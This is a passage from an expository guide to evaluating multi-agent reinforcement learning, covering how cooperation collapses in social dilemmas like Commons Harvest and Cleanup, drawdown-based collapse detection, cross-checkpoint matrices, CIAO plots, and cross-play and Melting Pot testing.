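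Eccles and colleagues also produced a clear collapse of cooperation in Cleanup. They took a selfish agent that had learned to clean the river alongside four reciprocating agents, filled the game with copies of it, and let the copies keep learning. Cleaning and total reward quickly fell. The agents had already been cooperating, so a lack of initial skill can't explain the fall.

Caftory and colleagues compared two learning methods in a version of Commons Harvest where the beam removes players, as in 2017. DQN (deep Q-network), the method Perolat and colleagues used, learns repeatedly from stored experience. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), now more common, adjusts the probability of each action directly and learns only from experience gathered with recent versions of the policy. PPO agents overharvested and never recovered, even with long training and under various settings. DQN agents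 reproduced the recovery but needed many more training steps.

Caftory and colleagues suggest that once PPO agents are all overharvesting, their new experience contains little else to learn from. They did not test this, and the DQN result comes from a single run. Exploration is another possible explanation. The PPO agents' incentive to act randomly shrank tenfold during training, while the 2017 agents still acted randomly on one step in ten at the end.

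Wu and Silva's results make it less likely that DQN is enough for a recovery. They trained ten DQN agents, equipped with a beam that removes players, for 10,000 episodes in each of ten separate runs. The average return per agent peaked near 67 early in training, then fell to about 50, while sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260.

| Selfish agents in | Learning method | Effect of the beam | After the fall |
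|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | DQN | Removes target | Recovery |
| Caftory and colleagues | DQN | Removes target | Recovery (one run) |
| Caftory and colleagues | PPO | Removes target | No recovery |
| Wu and Silva | DQN | Removes target | No recovery |
| Eccles and colleagues | A3C, a relative of PPO | Fines target | No recovery |

Selfish agents recovered from depletion only in experiments where they used DQN and could remove one another, but Wu and Silva's agents met both conditions and did not recover. Differences in maps, group sizes and network designs could explain the different results, but no one has varied these factors one at a time.

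Wei and colleagues found the same early peak and later decline in pairs of agents. Selfish pairs, inequity-averse pairs and pairs that received the group's average reward all improved quickly, then fell well below their peak and levelled off. The equality metric didn't reveal this decline, with final values between 0.88 and 0.99. Pairs with the altruistic and fair reward improved more slowly but never declined, and they ended about where the others had peaked. When Wei and colleagues varied the altruism and fairness in the reward, enough altruism eliminated the decline, whereas even a very strong preference for fairness only reduced it.

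The decline among pairs that shared the average reward is surprising. The agents in each pair had identical interests, so competing incentives can't explain why they depleted the apples. However, this pattern comes from only one random seed and may not be typical.

### Turning a curve into a detection rule

People who look at the same plot may disagree about whether it contains a collapse. A rule written down in advance holds every run to the same standard. The following rule is only an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary:

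1. Save a checkpoint every 100 training episodes.
2. Run each checkpoint through the same 50 test episodes, with learning and exploration switched off.
3. Compare its score with the running peak, the highest score so far in that run.
4. Record a collapse when the score is at least 30% below the running peak in five tests in a row.
5. Apply the rule to each random seed separately, and continue the run after recording a collapse.

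Freezing the policies during testing separates what the agents have learned from the random moves they make while learning. Hao and colleagues test frozen policies and score them with the game's original rewards, even when training uses multiplied rewards.

The fall from a running peak is a measure borrowed from finance, where it is called drawdown. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) uses it because it captures a long series of small losses as well as a sudden drop. The paper measures drawdown as a difference in score. A percentage of the peak is easier to read, but it is meaningless if fines can push scores below zero.

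Suppose a group reaches a peak of 400 apples per test episode. The rule then counts any score of 280 or less as a failed test:

| Training episode | Apples | Failed tests in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 400 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 270 | 1 |
| 1,300 | 350 | 0 |
| 1,400 | 260 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 240 | 2 |
| 1,600 | 250 | 3 |
| 1,700 | 230 | 4 |
| 1,800 | 240 | 5 |

The dip at episode 1,200 doesn't count because the group recovers by the next test. The rule records a collapse at episode 1,800, but the decline began by episode 1,400, so both episodes are worth reporting. If a healthy group had a 10% chance of failing any one test through bad luck, and the tests were independent, the chance of it failing all five tests in a given set would be 1 in 100,000.

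The running peak depends more on luck than the failed tests do. It is the highest of many noisy scores, so it tends to rise with the number of tests even if the agents don't improve. Chan and colleagues therefore advise comparing drawdowns only between experiments with equally frequent tests. Taking the median score of every three neighbouring tests before looking for the peak would also help.

Testing too rarely can hide changes in cooperation. If cooperation rises and falls every 1,000 episodes and the tests are also 1,000 episodes apart, every test lands on the same point of the cycle and the curve looks flat. Cooperation can also fall quickly. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), the average share of its resources that a language model contributed to a common pool fell from 81% to 31% within 50 training steps.

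A longer run can reveal a collapse that a shorter one would miss. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), most groups in Commons Harvest barely changed when training continued from 7 million to 14 million frames, but in one setting cooperation collapsed into fights with the beam. If a rule detects no collapse, that result applies only up to the point where training stopped.

Different metrics can support opposite conclusions about the same training run. In the 2017 experiment, a rule based on efficiency would register a fall and then a recovery, while a rule based on peace would register a problem starting just as efficiency improved. In their small version of Cleanup, Hao and colleagues pass a checkpoint only if total reward, apple collection and pollution control all meet a set standard.

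### A high start from untrained agents

The illustrative rule has a serious flaw in Commons Harvest. In the 2017 experiments, efficiency was near its maximum while the agents were still acting at random, so random play would have set the running peak. The rule would treat the later fall as a collapse of cooperation, even though the agents had never learned to cooperate. In Cleanup, no apples grow until somebody cleans the river, so untrained groups earn little or nothing and the problem doesn't arise.

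Turning off exploration during tests may lower the first scores, since an untrained network that always picks its highest-ranked action might just walk into a wall. But it won't fix the problem, because by episode 500 the agents could find apples but still couldn't harvest fast enough to exhaust them, so they would score high in a frozen test.

Hao and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from a checkpoint that has passed their test of cooperation. A researcher without one could test for restraint directly by placing a frozen agent beside an apple in a full patch and then beside the last apple in a patch. An agent that has learned restraint would take the first apple and leave the second, whereas one that moves at random would take both equally often. The running peak should start only once the agents show this difference.

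This check would also help during the rest of training. If efficiency falls while the difference remains, the agents may be failing for another reason, such as fighting. If efficiency is high but the difference has disappeared, the apples are lasting for a reason other than restraint, perhaps because the group relies on exclusion.

### What an average over seeds hides

Researchers usually train several groups that differ only in their random seed and plot the average. Suppose eight pairs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and six settle at 3 points a round while two collapse to 1. The average is 2.5, which no pair scored. That is only a 17% fall from 3, so the illustrative rule would detect no collapse in the average, although it would detect both collapses if applied to each seed.

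Averages can also hide cycles. If one pair alternates between long periods at 3 and long periods at 1, and another does the same in the opposite order, their average is always 2. The changes are visible in each seed's results, but the rule would record a collapse for both pairs if the low periods lasted five tests. A run should therefore continue after a recorded collapse. A later return to 3 would suggest a cycle, and a second fall would be stronger evidence of one.

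Averaging across pairs can also hide the timing of a collapse. If eight pairs drop abruptly from 3 to 1, one after another, the average falls in small steps of 0.25, and cooperation seems to be declining gradually in every pair.

Wei and colleagues' results in Cleanup show that similar averages can come from very different sets of runs. The researchers trained ten pairs of inequity-averse agents in the harder version, where the cleaning beam often fails. Both agents cleaned regularly in two pairs, only one did in seven, and neither did in one. Average efficiency was 0.14, almost the same as the 0.12 for selfish pairs. But the standard deviation, a measure of how far runs typically differ from the average, was 0.60 for the inequity-averse pairs and 0.03 for the selfish ones.

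How much runs vary also depends on the metric. In one of Wu and Silva's experiments, agents rewarded each other's good reputation but did not share their opinions. Sustainability differed widely between runs but the number of apples collected hardly did, because groups gathered similar harvests at quite different times.

Chan and colleagues note that scores during training often cluster near two levels, the starting level and the final one. They recommend reporting the spread of the middle half of the runs and the average of the worst runs. In the example of eight pairs, the worst quarter averages 1, which makes the collapse obvious.

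Hao and colleagues instead measure how long cooperation lasts in each run. If eight runs of 10,000 episodes include one collapse at episode 4,000 and one at 6,000, the average time before collapse, counted up to the end of training, is 8,750 episodes. The six surviving runs count as 10,000 each, so there is no need to estimate when they would have collapsed. This average should appear alongside the number of collapses, since different sets of runs could again have the same average.

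### Exploration or incentives

A rule can show when cooperation collapsed but not why. Weng and Lee separated two possible causes by varying payoffs and exploration independently in a population of 900 agents that share one network. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators each receive 1 and two defectors each receive 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1 + D and the cooperator gets −D. A larger D makes defection more tempting and cooperation riskier.

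Weng and Lee controlled exploration with a temperature setting. At a high temperature, agents choose almost at random, and at a low one they nearly always take the action with the higher score from the network. The researchers ran training with 30 random seeds for each combination of payoffs and exploration. They then switched off learning, set the temperature to 0.1 for every group and measured cooperation over 5,000 steps.

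Cooperation fell as D rose with exploration held constant, as expected from the incentives. It also fell as training exploration rose with D held constant. The payoffs and test temperature were the same across those groups, so exploration must have changed what the network learned.

Groups tested at the same temperature can still differ in how randomly they act. Weng and Lee found that more exploration in training shrank the gap between the network's ratings of the two actions. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent takes the higher-rated action 99% of the time if the ratings differ by 0.5, but only 73% of the time if they differ by 0.1. The extra randomness from a smaller gap moves cooperation towards 50%, so it can't explain levels far below that.

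Weng and Lee report the same decline when agents always take the higher-rated action, which would rule out randomness in the test altogether. But they give the temperature for this check as 1, which under their own formula would make the choices more random than in the main tests.

A more basic problem is that exploration and incentives may not be separate causes. A partner that is exploring will sometimes defect by accident, so cooperating with it earns less. More exploration can therefore give agents a better reason to defect even when the payoff table stays the same.

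One of Weng and Lee's variations suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They gave the agents two extra pieces of information, the current temperature and how far training had progressed. With the same payoffs and levels of exploration, cooperation now stayed steady or rose slightly as exploration increased. Giving the agents only one of the two pieces was much less reliable. Their explanation is that the original agents couldn't tell what their neighbours' moves meant, since four cooperating neighbours might reflect stable cooperation at one stage of training and chance at another.

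Weng and Lee also divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. Cooperation was then less sensitive to exploration and partly recovered at high exploration levels, but it was much lower overall. To locate the collapse, they had to use a threshold of 15% cooperation, compared with 55% for the single network.

A researcher whose agents have stopped cooperating can run similar comparisons. If frozen checkpoints cooperate once exploration is off, random moves caused the apparent loss. If they don't, the researcher can retrain from the last cooperative checkpoint with the same payoffs but less exploration. If cooperation survives, exploration contributed to the loss. Retraining with a smaller temptation to defect tests the effect of incentives, and multiplying every reward by a constant, as Hao and colleagues did, tests whether the learning method caused the loss. Each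 comparison needs several seeds, because cooperation may survive in a single rerun by chance.

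## Playing current agents against their own past checkpoints

A training curve shows how well agents do with their current partners, who are also learning. In a purely competitive game, this makes the curve almost useless for judging progress. Two fencers who train only with each other and improve at the same rate will each keep winning about half their bouts, as they would if neither improved. Evolutionary biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in place. A rising score is also ambiguous, because an agent wins more often either when it improves or when its opponents get worse.

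The curve is more informative in a social dilemma, where a fall from 3 points a round to 1 is a loss for both players. But it can't show whether the agents could still handle the partners they met a thousand episodes earlier. Researchers test this by pairing the current agents with frozen checkpoints of those partners.

### Ancestral opponents

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller developed the method in 1995 while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders in two separate populations. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, describe the procedure, which is short for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". With populations A and B, it works like this:

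1. In every generation, save the highest-scoring individual from each population.
2. After the run ends, take A's champion from one generation and play it against B's champion from the same generation, then against B's champion from every earlier generation.
3. Do the same for A's champions from all the other generations.
4. Plot each result as a shaded cell in a grid, with A's generations along one axis and B's along the other. The bigger the win for A, the darker the cell.

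Playing each champion against opponents from earlier generations fills half of the grid. Miconi and Channon's *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* describes a later version that also plays each champion against opponents from later generations, which fills the other half.

Cliff and Miller predicted what the grid would look like in two ideal cases. If A improves steadily, its champions beat all their ancestral opponents, the oldest by the widest margin, so the shading changes smoothly with distance from the diagonal. If the populations cycle, a champion beats recent opponents, loses to those from some generations earlier, and beats those from earlier still. In a regular cycle, the result depends only on how many generations separate the two players, so cells with the same result line up in diagonal bands.

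### Three studies of rock-paper-scissors

Cartlidge and Bullock tested these predictions in rock-paper-scissors, a game where cycling is easy to produce. Two populations played for 256 generations, and each player met every member of the other population in a match of ten bouts. The researchers varied how players encoded their strategies and whether success affected reproduction.

In one study, each player consisted of its probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors. Mutations usually changed these only modestly. When one population favoured paper, the other soon shifted to scissors, which pushed the first towards rock. The populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the grid showed the predicted diagonal bands, most clearly after image processing removed the fine detail.

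In another study, each player was a small machine that chose its next move according to the opponent's previous one. Mutations now tended either to change nothing or to overturn the whole strategy, so useful changes sometimes took a long time to appear. One population's champions were losing with rock at generation 23 and did not switch to scissors until generation 37. The populations still cycled, but at irregular intervals, and the bands were replaced by a patchwork of rectangles, which Cartlidge and Bullock call tartan. Each rectangle covers a period when neither side's champion changed its strategy.

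The last study used the same machines but let them reproduce at random rather than by score, so their strategies changed only by drift. The grid was again a patchwork. A patchwork can therefore come from irregular cycling or from populations that are not responding to each other. Cartlidge and Bullock show one representative run of each kind and do not measure how much the two patchworks differ. A statistical test might separate them, but a researcher looking at the grid could easily confuse them.

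Patchworks are common in published work. Of 22 grids that Cartlidge and Bullock found, 10 were patchworks, 8 showed progress, 4 showed no progress, and none had regular bands. Some researchers had interpreted their patchworks as evidence of cycling.

Cartlidge and Bullock expect irregular cycles to be much more common than regular ones, because the time it takes to discover a counter-strategy varies. One population may also beat the other so completely that all the losers score alike. Selection then can't favour any of them, and they drift until a useful mutation appears. Cartlidge and Bullock found fairly regular bands in a simulation of three competing strains of bacteria, but all three strategies were always present somewhere, so none had to be rediscovered.

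### Looking at strategies as well as results

The grid shows who beats whom, which is only indirect evidence that the populations are returning to earlier strategies. Cartlidge and Bullock therefore recommend two more plots.

An event plot marks each generation in which a chosen event occurs. Cartlidge and Bullock marked the generations when A's champion played paper more than 66% of the time, and those when B's champion played rock more than 66% of the time. Under regular cycling, the two marks alternated at steady intervals. Under irregular cycling, rock in B was always followed by paper in A, although on two of eight occasions paper appeared without rock before it. Under drift, the marks had no consistent order.

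A strategy plot directly shows how often each population plays rock, paper and scissors over time. When the populations were drifting, one's strategy did not help predict the other's. This is strong evidence against cycling, which requires each population to respond to the other.

Both plots depend on the researcher knowing which behaviours matter. Those behaviours are obvious in rock-paper-scissors but take more thought to identify in a game like Commons Harvest, where a policy maps thousands of possible observations to actions.

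### Why winning is the wrong measure in a social dilemma

Pursuers and evaders have opposite goals, so a single number can describe the result of a match. A single number would be misleading in the prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner because it defects only after its partner has, so a table of wins and losses would rank it below always defect. Yet two tit-for-tat players together score three times as much as two players that always defect.

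A cross-checkpoint matrix, which pairs every saved checkpoint of a run with every other, should also record both players' payoffs, because one player's payoff alone can't distinguish cooperation from exploitation. An agent that averages 3 points a round might be cooperating with a partner that also earns 3. Or it might be earning 5 points by exploiting its partner in half the rounds and 1 point from mutual defection in the other half, which leaves the partner with an average of only 0.5.

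Imagine a run that produces four checkpoints: always defect, tit-for-tat, always cooperate and always defect again. Each pair plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The average payoffs per round are as follows, with the row checkpoint's first:

| | 1: always defect | 2: tit-for-tat | 3: always cooperate | 4: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: always defect** | 1, 1 | 1.04, 0.99 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
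| **2: tit-for-tat** | 0.99, 1.04 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0.99, 1.04 |
| **3: always cooperate** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **4: always defect** | 1, 1 | 1.04, 0.99 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The main diagonal gives the self-play payoffs, which are 1, 3, 3 and 1. Cooperation develops, lasts for two checkpoints and then collapses. An ordinary reward curve would show the same pattern.

The first column, where each checkpoint plays the original defector, shows the forgetting. Tit-for-tat earns 0.99, close to the maximum of 1 possible against a partner that always defects, while always cooperate earns 0. The run lost its defence against defectors between checkpoints 2 and 3, but the self-play payoff stayed at 3, so the matrix gives a warning one checkpoint before cooperation collapses.

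The matrix also helps to explain the collapse. Checkpoint 4 earns 5 against checkpoint 3 but only 1.04 against checkpoint 2, so defection became profitable only after the agents had stopped retaliating. If both checkpoints in a pair had earned little, a failure to coordinate would have been as plausible an explanation as exploitation.

Checkpoint 4 has the same row as checkpoint 1, which suggests that the run has returned to where it started. It would have to repeat the sequence to count as cycling. Identical rows show only that two checkpoints do equally well against the partners in the table. For example, if the run had saved no defector, tit-for-tat and always cooperate would have identical rows.

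Recording only wins would make the collapse of cooperation in this run look like progress, because checkpoint 4 beats checkpoints 2 and 3 and draws with checkpoint 1.

Averaging each row doesn't solve the problem. Always defect averages 2.01 points against the four checkpoints, slightly more than tit-for-tat's 1.995. Without the column for always cooperate, always defect averages 1.01 and tit-for-tat 1.66. The ranking therefore depends on how many easily exploited checkpoints the researcher happened to save.

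It is better to compare each payoff with what a capable cooperator would get. Such an agent should earn about 3 with every cooperative ancestor and about 1 with every ancestor that always defects, and it should not let the defectors earn much more than 1. Checkpoint 2 meets this standard in every cell.

### Strategy plots for the prisoner's dilemma

Cartlidge and Bullock's advice to look at strategies directly is easy to follow here. Two probabilities distinguish the checkpoints:

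| | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **1: always defect** | 0% | 0% |
| **2: tit-for-tat** | 100% | 0% |
| **3: always cooperate** | 100% | 100% |
| **4: always defect** | 0% | 0% |

In a plot of both probabilities over training, a cycle would appear as a repeated sequence in which the agents begin to cooperate with cooperators, then stop retaliating, then stop cooperating. Under pure drift, these changes would come in no particular order. Measuring the second probability requires a scripted partner that defects on chosen rounds, because cooperating agents give each other nothing to retaliate against.

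Such a run is more likely to produce a patchwork than neat bands, because the agents' tendency to retaliate can fade by drift while everyone cooperates. It may fade quickly or slowly, so the time before defection becomes profitable varies.

In Commons Harvest, the equivalents might be the test of whether an agent leaves the last apple in a patch, and how often it fires at a neighbour who is about to take that apple. In Cleanup, they might be how much an agent cleans when the others do and when they don't.

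### Mixing old and new agents in a group

In games with more than two players, researchers also have to decide how many places to give each checkpoint. With 100 checkpoints, there are about 92 million ways to fill the five places in a Cleanup group, even ignoring who takes which place. Testing only groups in which one visiting checkpoint joins four copies of another reduces this to 9,900.

Placing one current agent among old ones shows whether it has learned to exploit its former partners, while placing an old agent among current ones shows whether the present group can cope with that agent's earlier behaviour. For example, a group of restrained harvesters might earn well with a restrained visitor but lose its apples to a greedy one from early in training.

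Differences in skill complicate the comparison. An old agent in Commons Harvest might collect 100 apples when playing with agents from its own stage of training and 40 when playing with current agents. The current agents could be driving it away with the beam, or they could be better at finding apples. Counting how often they hit it with the beam would help distinguish these explanations.

Specialisation causes another problem in Cleanup, where a few agents may do most of the cleaning. If a researcher builds a mixed group entirely from harvesters, the river fills with waste and everyone scores badly, even though each agent came from a cooperative group. Replacing a cleaner with the same agent's earlier checkpoint avoids this if the agent was already cleaning by then.

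### Win rates across 100 checkpoints

Reinforcement learning researchers use the same kind of matrix in competitive games. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, compared several ways of choosing an agent's training opponents. Their agents played ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors and could remember the last three rounds. The researchers saved 100 checkpoints from each training run and recorded how often each one beat every other.

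Each row of the matrix gives one checkpoint's win rates, with older opponents to the left of the diagonal and newer ones to the right. If every checkpoint were better than the one before it, all the win rates would be above 50% to the left of the diagonal and below 50% to the right.

| Training opponents | Pattern in the matrix |
|---|---|
| The agent's latest policy | Beats its immediate predecessors but alternates between winning and losing further back |
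| The most recent half of its history | Usually beats the checkpoints in that half but loses to those just outside it |
| Its entire history | Close to the ideal |
| A calculated mixture of past policies | Improves at first, but checkpoints after the 37th lose to the 20th to 26th |

The agents trained on half of their history show that forgetting can depend on the choice of training partners. When an old policy drops out of the training set, the agent stops practising against it and soon becomes vulnerable to it. The calculated mixture came from a method called policy-space response oracles, which treats the matrix as a game, solves it, and trains the next agent against the solution. Each matrix comes from a single run, though Hernandez and colleagues describe the runs as representative.

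They then compared whole sets of checkpoints from different training methods. They put one set's win rates against the other in a matrix W and subtracted one half, so that an even match counts as zero. Each side then chooses among its own checkpoints with probabilities that make it as hard to beat as possible. If p and q are these probabilities, the result is

v = pᵀ(W − ½)q

A positive v means that the first set is stronger. As training progressed, v settled near zero in every comparison between agents trained against their latest policy and agents trained in other ways. The agents with a near-ideal matrix were no stronger as a set than the agents that cycled, and were sometimes slightly weaker.

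Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the cycling agents had quickly produced specialists in rock, paper and scissors, which a player can combine into almost any strategy in this game. So v describes the whole collection, not its latest member. Three specialists may be impossible to beat when the player mixes them well, even though each one alone always loses to the right opponent. If a researcher plans to deploy only the final checkpoint, that checkpoint's row is more relevant than v.

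Hernandez and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to games with more players or with partly shared interests. Their ideal pattern does not extend to social dilemmas, where a new checkpoint that beats all the cooperative checkpoints before it may just have learned to defect.

### Noise, cost and thinning

Each matrix cell is an estimate and can be rough. Hernandez and colleagues played 30 games per cell. For two equally good players, 95% of such estimates fall within about 18 percentage points of the true 50%. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) tested agents in simulated badminton against 30 saved checkpoints and played 200 rallies per cell, which narrows the range to about 7 points. If all 900 cells had a true value of 50%, about 45 would still fall outside that range by chance, so patches of neighbouring deviations are more convincing than isolated ones. Ding found that later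 checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but that some patches away from the diagonal broke this order.

Ding also summarised the results with ratings like those in chess. Each policy i gets a rating ρᵢ, and the predicted chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = exp(ρᵢ) / (exp(ρᵢ) + exp(ρⱼ))

Ratings help compare training methods across many matches, but they rank all the policies on a single scale. If rock, paper and scissors specialists play each other equally often, all three receive the same rating, and the formula predicts an even match for every pair, although one side always wins. Ding therefore reports the matrix next to the ratings.

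The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of checkpoints. In a two-player social dilemma, 100 checkpoints form 5,050 pairs, including each checkpoint with itself. Those self-pairings have to be played because their results aren't known in advance, unlike in a competitive game where the result is 50% by definition. At 30 games per pair, the total is 151,500 games, which takes little compute for the prisoner's dilemma but a lot when each game lasts 1,000 steps and runs a neural network for every player.

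Miconi and Channon evolved two populations of simulated creatures for 500 generations, with the creatures fighting for control of a cube. They kept only every tenth champion, which cut the full matrix from 250,000 pairings to 2,500. They argue that this loses only short-term detail and makes long-term patterns easier to see.

In one such pattern, a population suddenly lost a champion that could defeat every champion the opposing population produced in the entire run, including later ones. The population replaced it with a creature that did even better against the current opponent. The opposing population then found a way to beat the replacement and took the lead. Selection had rewarded performance against the current opponent at the expense of more general ability. Similarly, agents surrounded by cooperators have no reason to keep their defences.

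In a social dilemma, widely spaced checkpoints can miss important short-term changes. In the four-checkpoint example, a researcher who kept only checkpoints 1 and 4 would see two identical defectors and no sign of cooperation. A coarse matrix therefore works best as a first pass, after which the researcher can add checkpoints wherever neighbouring rows differ. During training, testing each new checkpoint against a few contrasting old ones takes less compute. Five old checkpoints and 100 new ones require only 500 pairings.

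*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes Stanley and Miikkulainen's dominance tournament, which requires even fewer matches. The first champion starts a list of dominant strategies, and a later champion joins only if it beats every strategy on the list. Most champions therefore need to play only a few opponents. But the method discards most of the information in the matrix, and it fails in the prisoner's dilemma. No strategy can outscore always defect in a match, so if the first checkpoint always defects, the list never grows, however well later checkpoints cooperate.

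### Beating one's ancestors and being good in general

Success against old checkpoints doesn't guarantee success against other opponents. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) distinguishes local progress, against current opponents, from historical progress, against past ones, and global progress, against new ones. In one of its predator-prey experiments, the predators made historical progress until generation 130,000 but global progress only until generation 80,000. In between, they kept getting better at beating past prey without improving against prey from generation 150,000.

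The choice of training opponents can improve one kind of progress at the expense of another. Miconi and Channon recount an earlier predator-prey experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, in which agents trained against past champions beat their own ancestors more reliably but, in some circumstances, still lost to agents trained without past champions. The difference can also be small. For the card game Big 2, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that training against saved checkpoints gave slightly lower win rates against outside opponents than training against the current policy. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) compared four training methods in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, and only one produced global progress.

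In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured cycling and general ability separately in Core War, a game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. A language model rewrote the programs, and an evolutionary search kept the best. In each round, the search looked for a program that could defeat the winners of the previous K rounds. The researchers ran this process from 96 starting programs and varied K.

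They counted a cycle whenever three programs formed a loop, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. Increasing K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of loops by 77%, so training against a longer history made the order of strength more consistent. But the count doesn't show whether a run cycled over time, because a run could produce a, b and c once each, never return to any of them, and still have the loop counted. Showing that the run was revisiting old behaviour would require an event plot or a comparison of strategies.

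To measure general ability, Kumar and colleagues played each program against 317 human-written programs that it had not trained against. The share it beat or tied rose over the rounds for every value of K, including K = 1, where loops were most common. A run can therefore produce programs that do better against unfamiliar opponents even while they beat one another in loops.

Programs trained against a single fixed opponent fared much worse. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate specialist against each of 294 human-written programs. For 96.3% of those programs, at least one specialist could win or tie, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of all 294.

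## Testing with partners from outside the training run

Old checkpoints come from the same training run as the agents they test, so an agent may do well with all of them by relying on habits that the whole run shares. To check for this, researchers use cross-play, in which they repeat the training with different random seeds and pair agents from separate runs. Alternatively, they use held-out co-players, which are partners built for testing and kept out of training. Cross-play partners require only extra training time, but they learned the same game by the same method and often behave alike. Designers can make held-out co-players as greedy or generous as they like.

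### Cross-play between separate runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of how much agents lose in cross-play, which they call joint policy correlation. For a two-player game it works like this:

1. Train a pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed.
2. Take player 1 from any run and player 2 from any run, and let them play 100 episodes.
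3. Enter their average combined return in a matrix, with player 1's run as the row and player 2's run as the column.
4. Compare the diagonal, where the two agents trained together, with the other cells, where they had never met.

If D̄ is the average of the diagonal and Ō the average of the other cells, the proportional loss is

R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

In laser tag, one of the games tested, two agents move around a map they can only partly see, and an agent scores a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. On the smallest of three maps, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 points per episode. Pairs from separate runs scored 20.03, or 34.2% less, even though every agent had trained on the same map by the same method.

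| Game | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

For the medium map, Lanctot and colleagues report a loss of 62.5%, but the loss calculated from their averages is 60.7%. The loss grew with the size of the map, as each agent saw less of what was going on. There was almost no loss in Gathering or in Pathfind, where both agents score once both have reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games don't require coordination. Their version of Gathering has apples but no tagging, so the result may not apply to the version where players can knock each other out.

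Training each agent to respond to a mixture of other policies reduced the loss to 5.5% on the small map and 15% on the large one. On the small map, pairs that had trained together scored slightly less than before (28.20 instead of 30.44), but pairs from separate runs scored much more (26.63 instead of 20.03).

In a social dilemma, the combined return can hide the most important result, that one player is exploiting the other. Suppose three runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma end with a pair of tit-for-tat players, a pair that always cooperates and a pair that always defects. Over 100 rounds, partners from the same run (the diagonal cells of the matrix) earn a combined 6, 6 and 2 points per round, an average of 4.67. Partners from different runs average 4.34, so the proportional loss is only 7%. But when the agents that always cooperate meet the defectors, their return falls from 3 points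 per round to 0, while the defectors' return rises from 1 to 5. The matrix should therefore record each player's return separately, as a cross-checkpoint matrix should.

A loss of zero isn't necessarily a good result either, because if cooperation had collapsed in all three runs, every cell would be 2 and swapping partners would change nothing.

### Mismatched conventions or defection

Agents can fail in cross-play even when their interests don't conflict. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game where two players each choose one of ten levers and score 1 point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together soon agree on a lever and score 1 every time. But nothing distinguishes the levers, so separate runs usually settle on different ones, and two agents from different runs match only about one time in ten.

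Hu and colleagues then lower the payoff of one lever to 0.9. Agents trained by self-play still settle on one of the other nine, because each of those is worth a full point. But with a stranger, the 0.9 lever is the best choice, since it is the only one that both players can single out. Hu and colleagues teach agents this by shuffling the labels of equivalent actions and situations separately for each player during training, so that the players can't rely on an arbitrary agreement. Agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever and kept their score when they met partners from other runs.

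Agents in social dilemmas also reach arbitrary agreements. Suppose two agents in Cleanup take turns cleaning the river. In one run the agent that starts on the left cleans first, and in another the agent on the right does. If a researcher pairs the left agent from the first run with the right agent from the second, both clean at once and then both harvest while the river fills with waste. Their harvest drops even though each agent cleans as much as before.

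The two players' returns help to separate this from defection, but they aren't always enough:

| Cause of the loss | Agent's return | Partner's return | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched conventions | Falls | Falls | Both do their share, but at the wrong time or place |
| One-sided exploitation | Rises | Falls | One overharvests or stops cleaning |
| Mutual defection | Falls | Falls | Both overharvest or stop cleaning |

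Hu and colleagues' idea suggests a more direct test. A researcher could mirror the map for one of the two Cleanup agents, so that it sees itself on the other side. If the pair's harvest recovers, their conventions about who goes first had merely conflicted. Mirroring would not help if one of them had stopped cleaning altogether. The spread of losses across the matrix is another clue. An agent with an unusual convention should still do well with agents from any run that shares it, whereas an agent that exploits others will lower its partners' returns in most pairings.

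### Melting Pot

Cross-play shows only how agents respond to behaviour that training happens to produce. If every run ends with restrained harvesters, no pairing will include a greedy one. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced a public suite of tests with partners whose behaviour the researchers chose.

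*Melting Pot* calls the physical part of a game, including its map and rules, the substrate. The agents under test are the focal population, and the held-out co-players are the background population. A substrate combined with a background population is a scenario. The focal agents can train on the substrate for any length of time, but they first meet the background population during the test, when they no longer learn. The original suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and added games where players have different roles.

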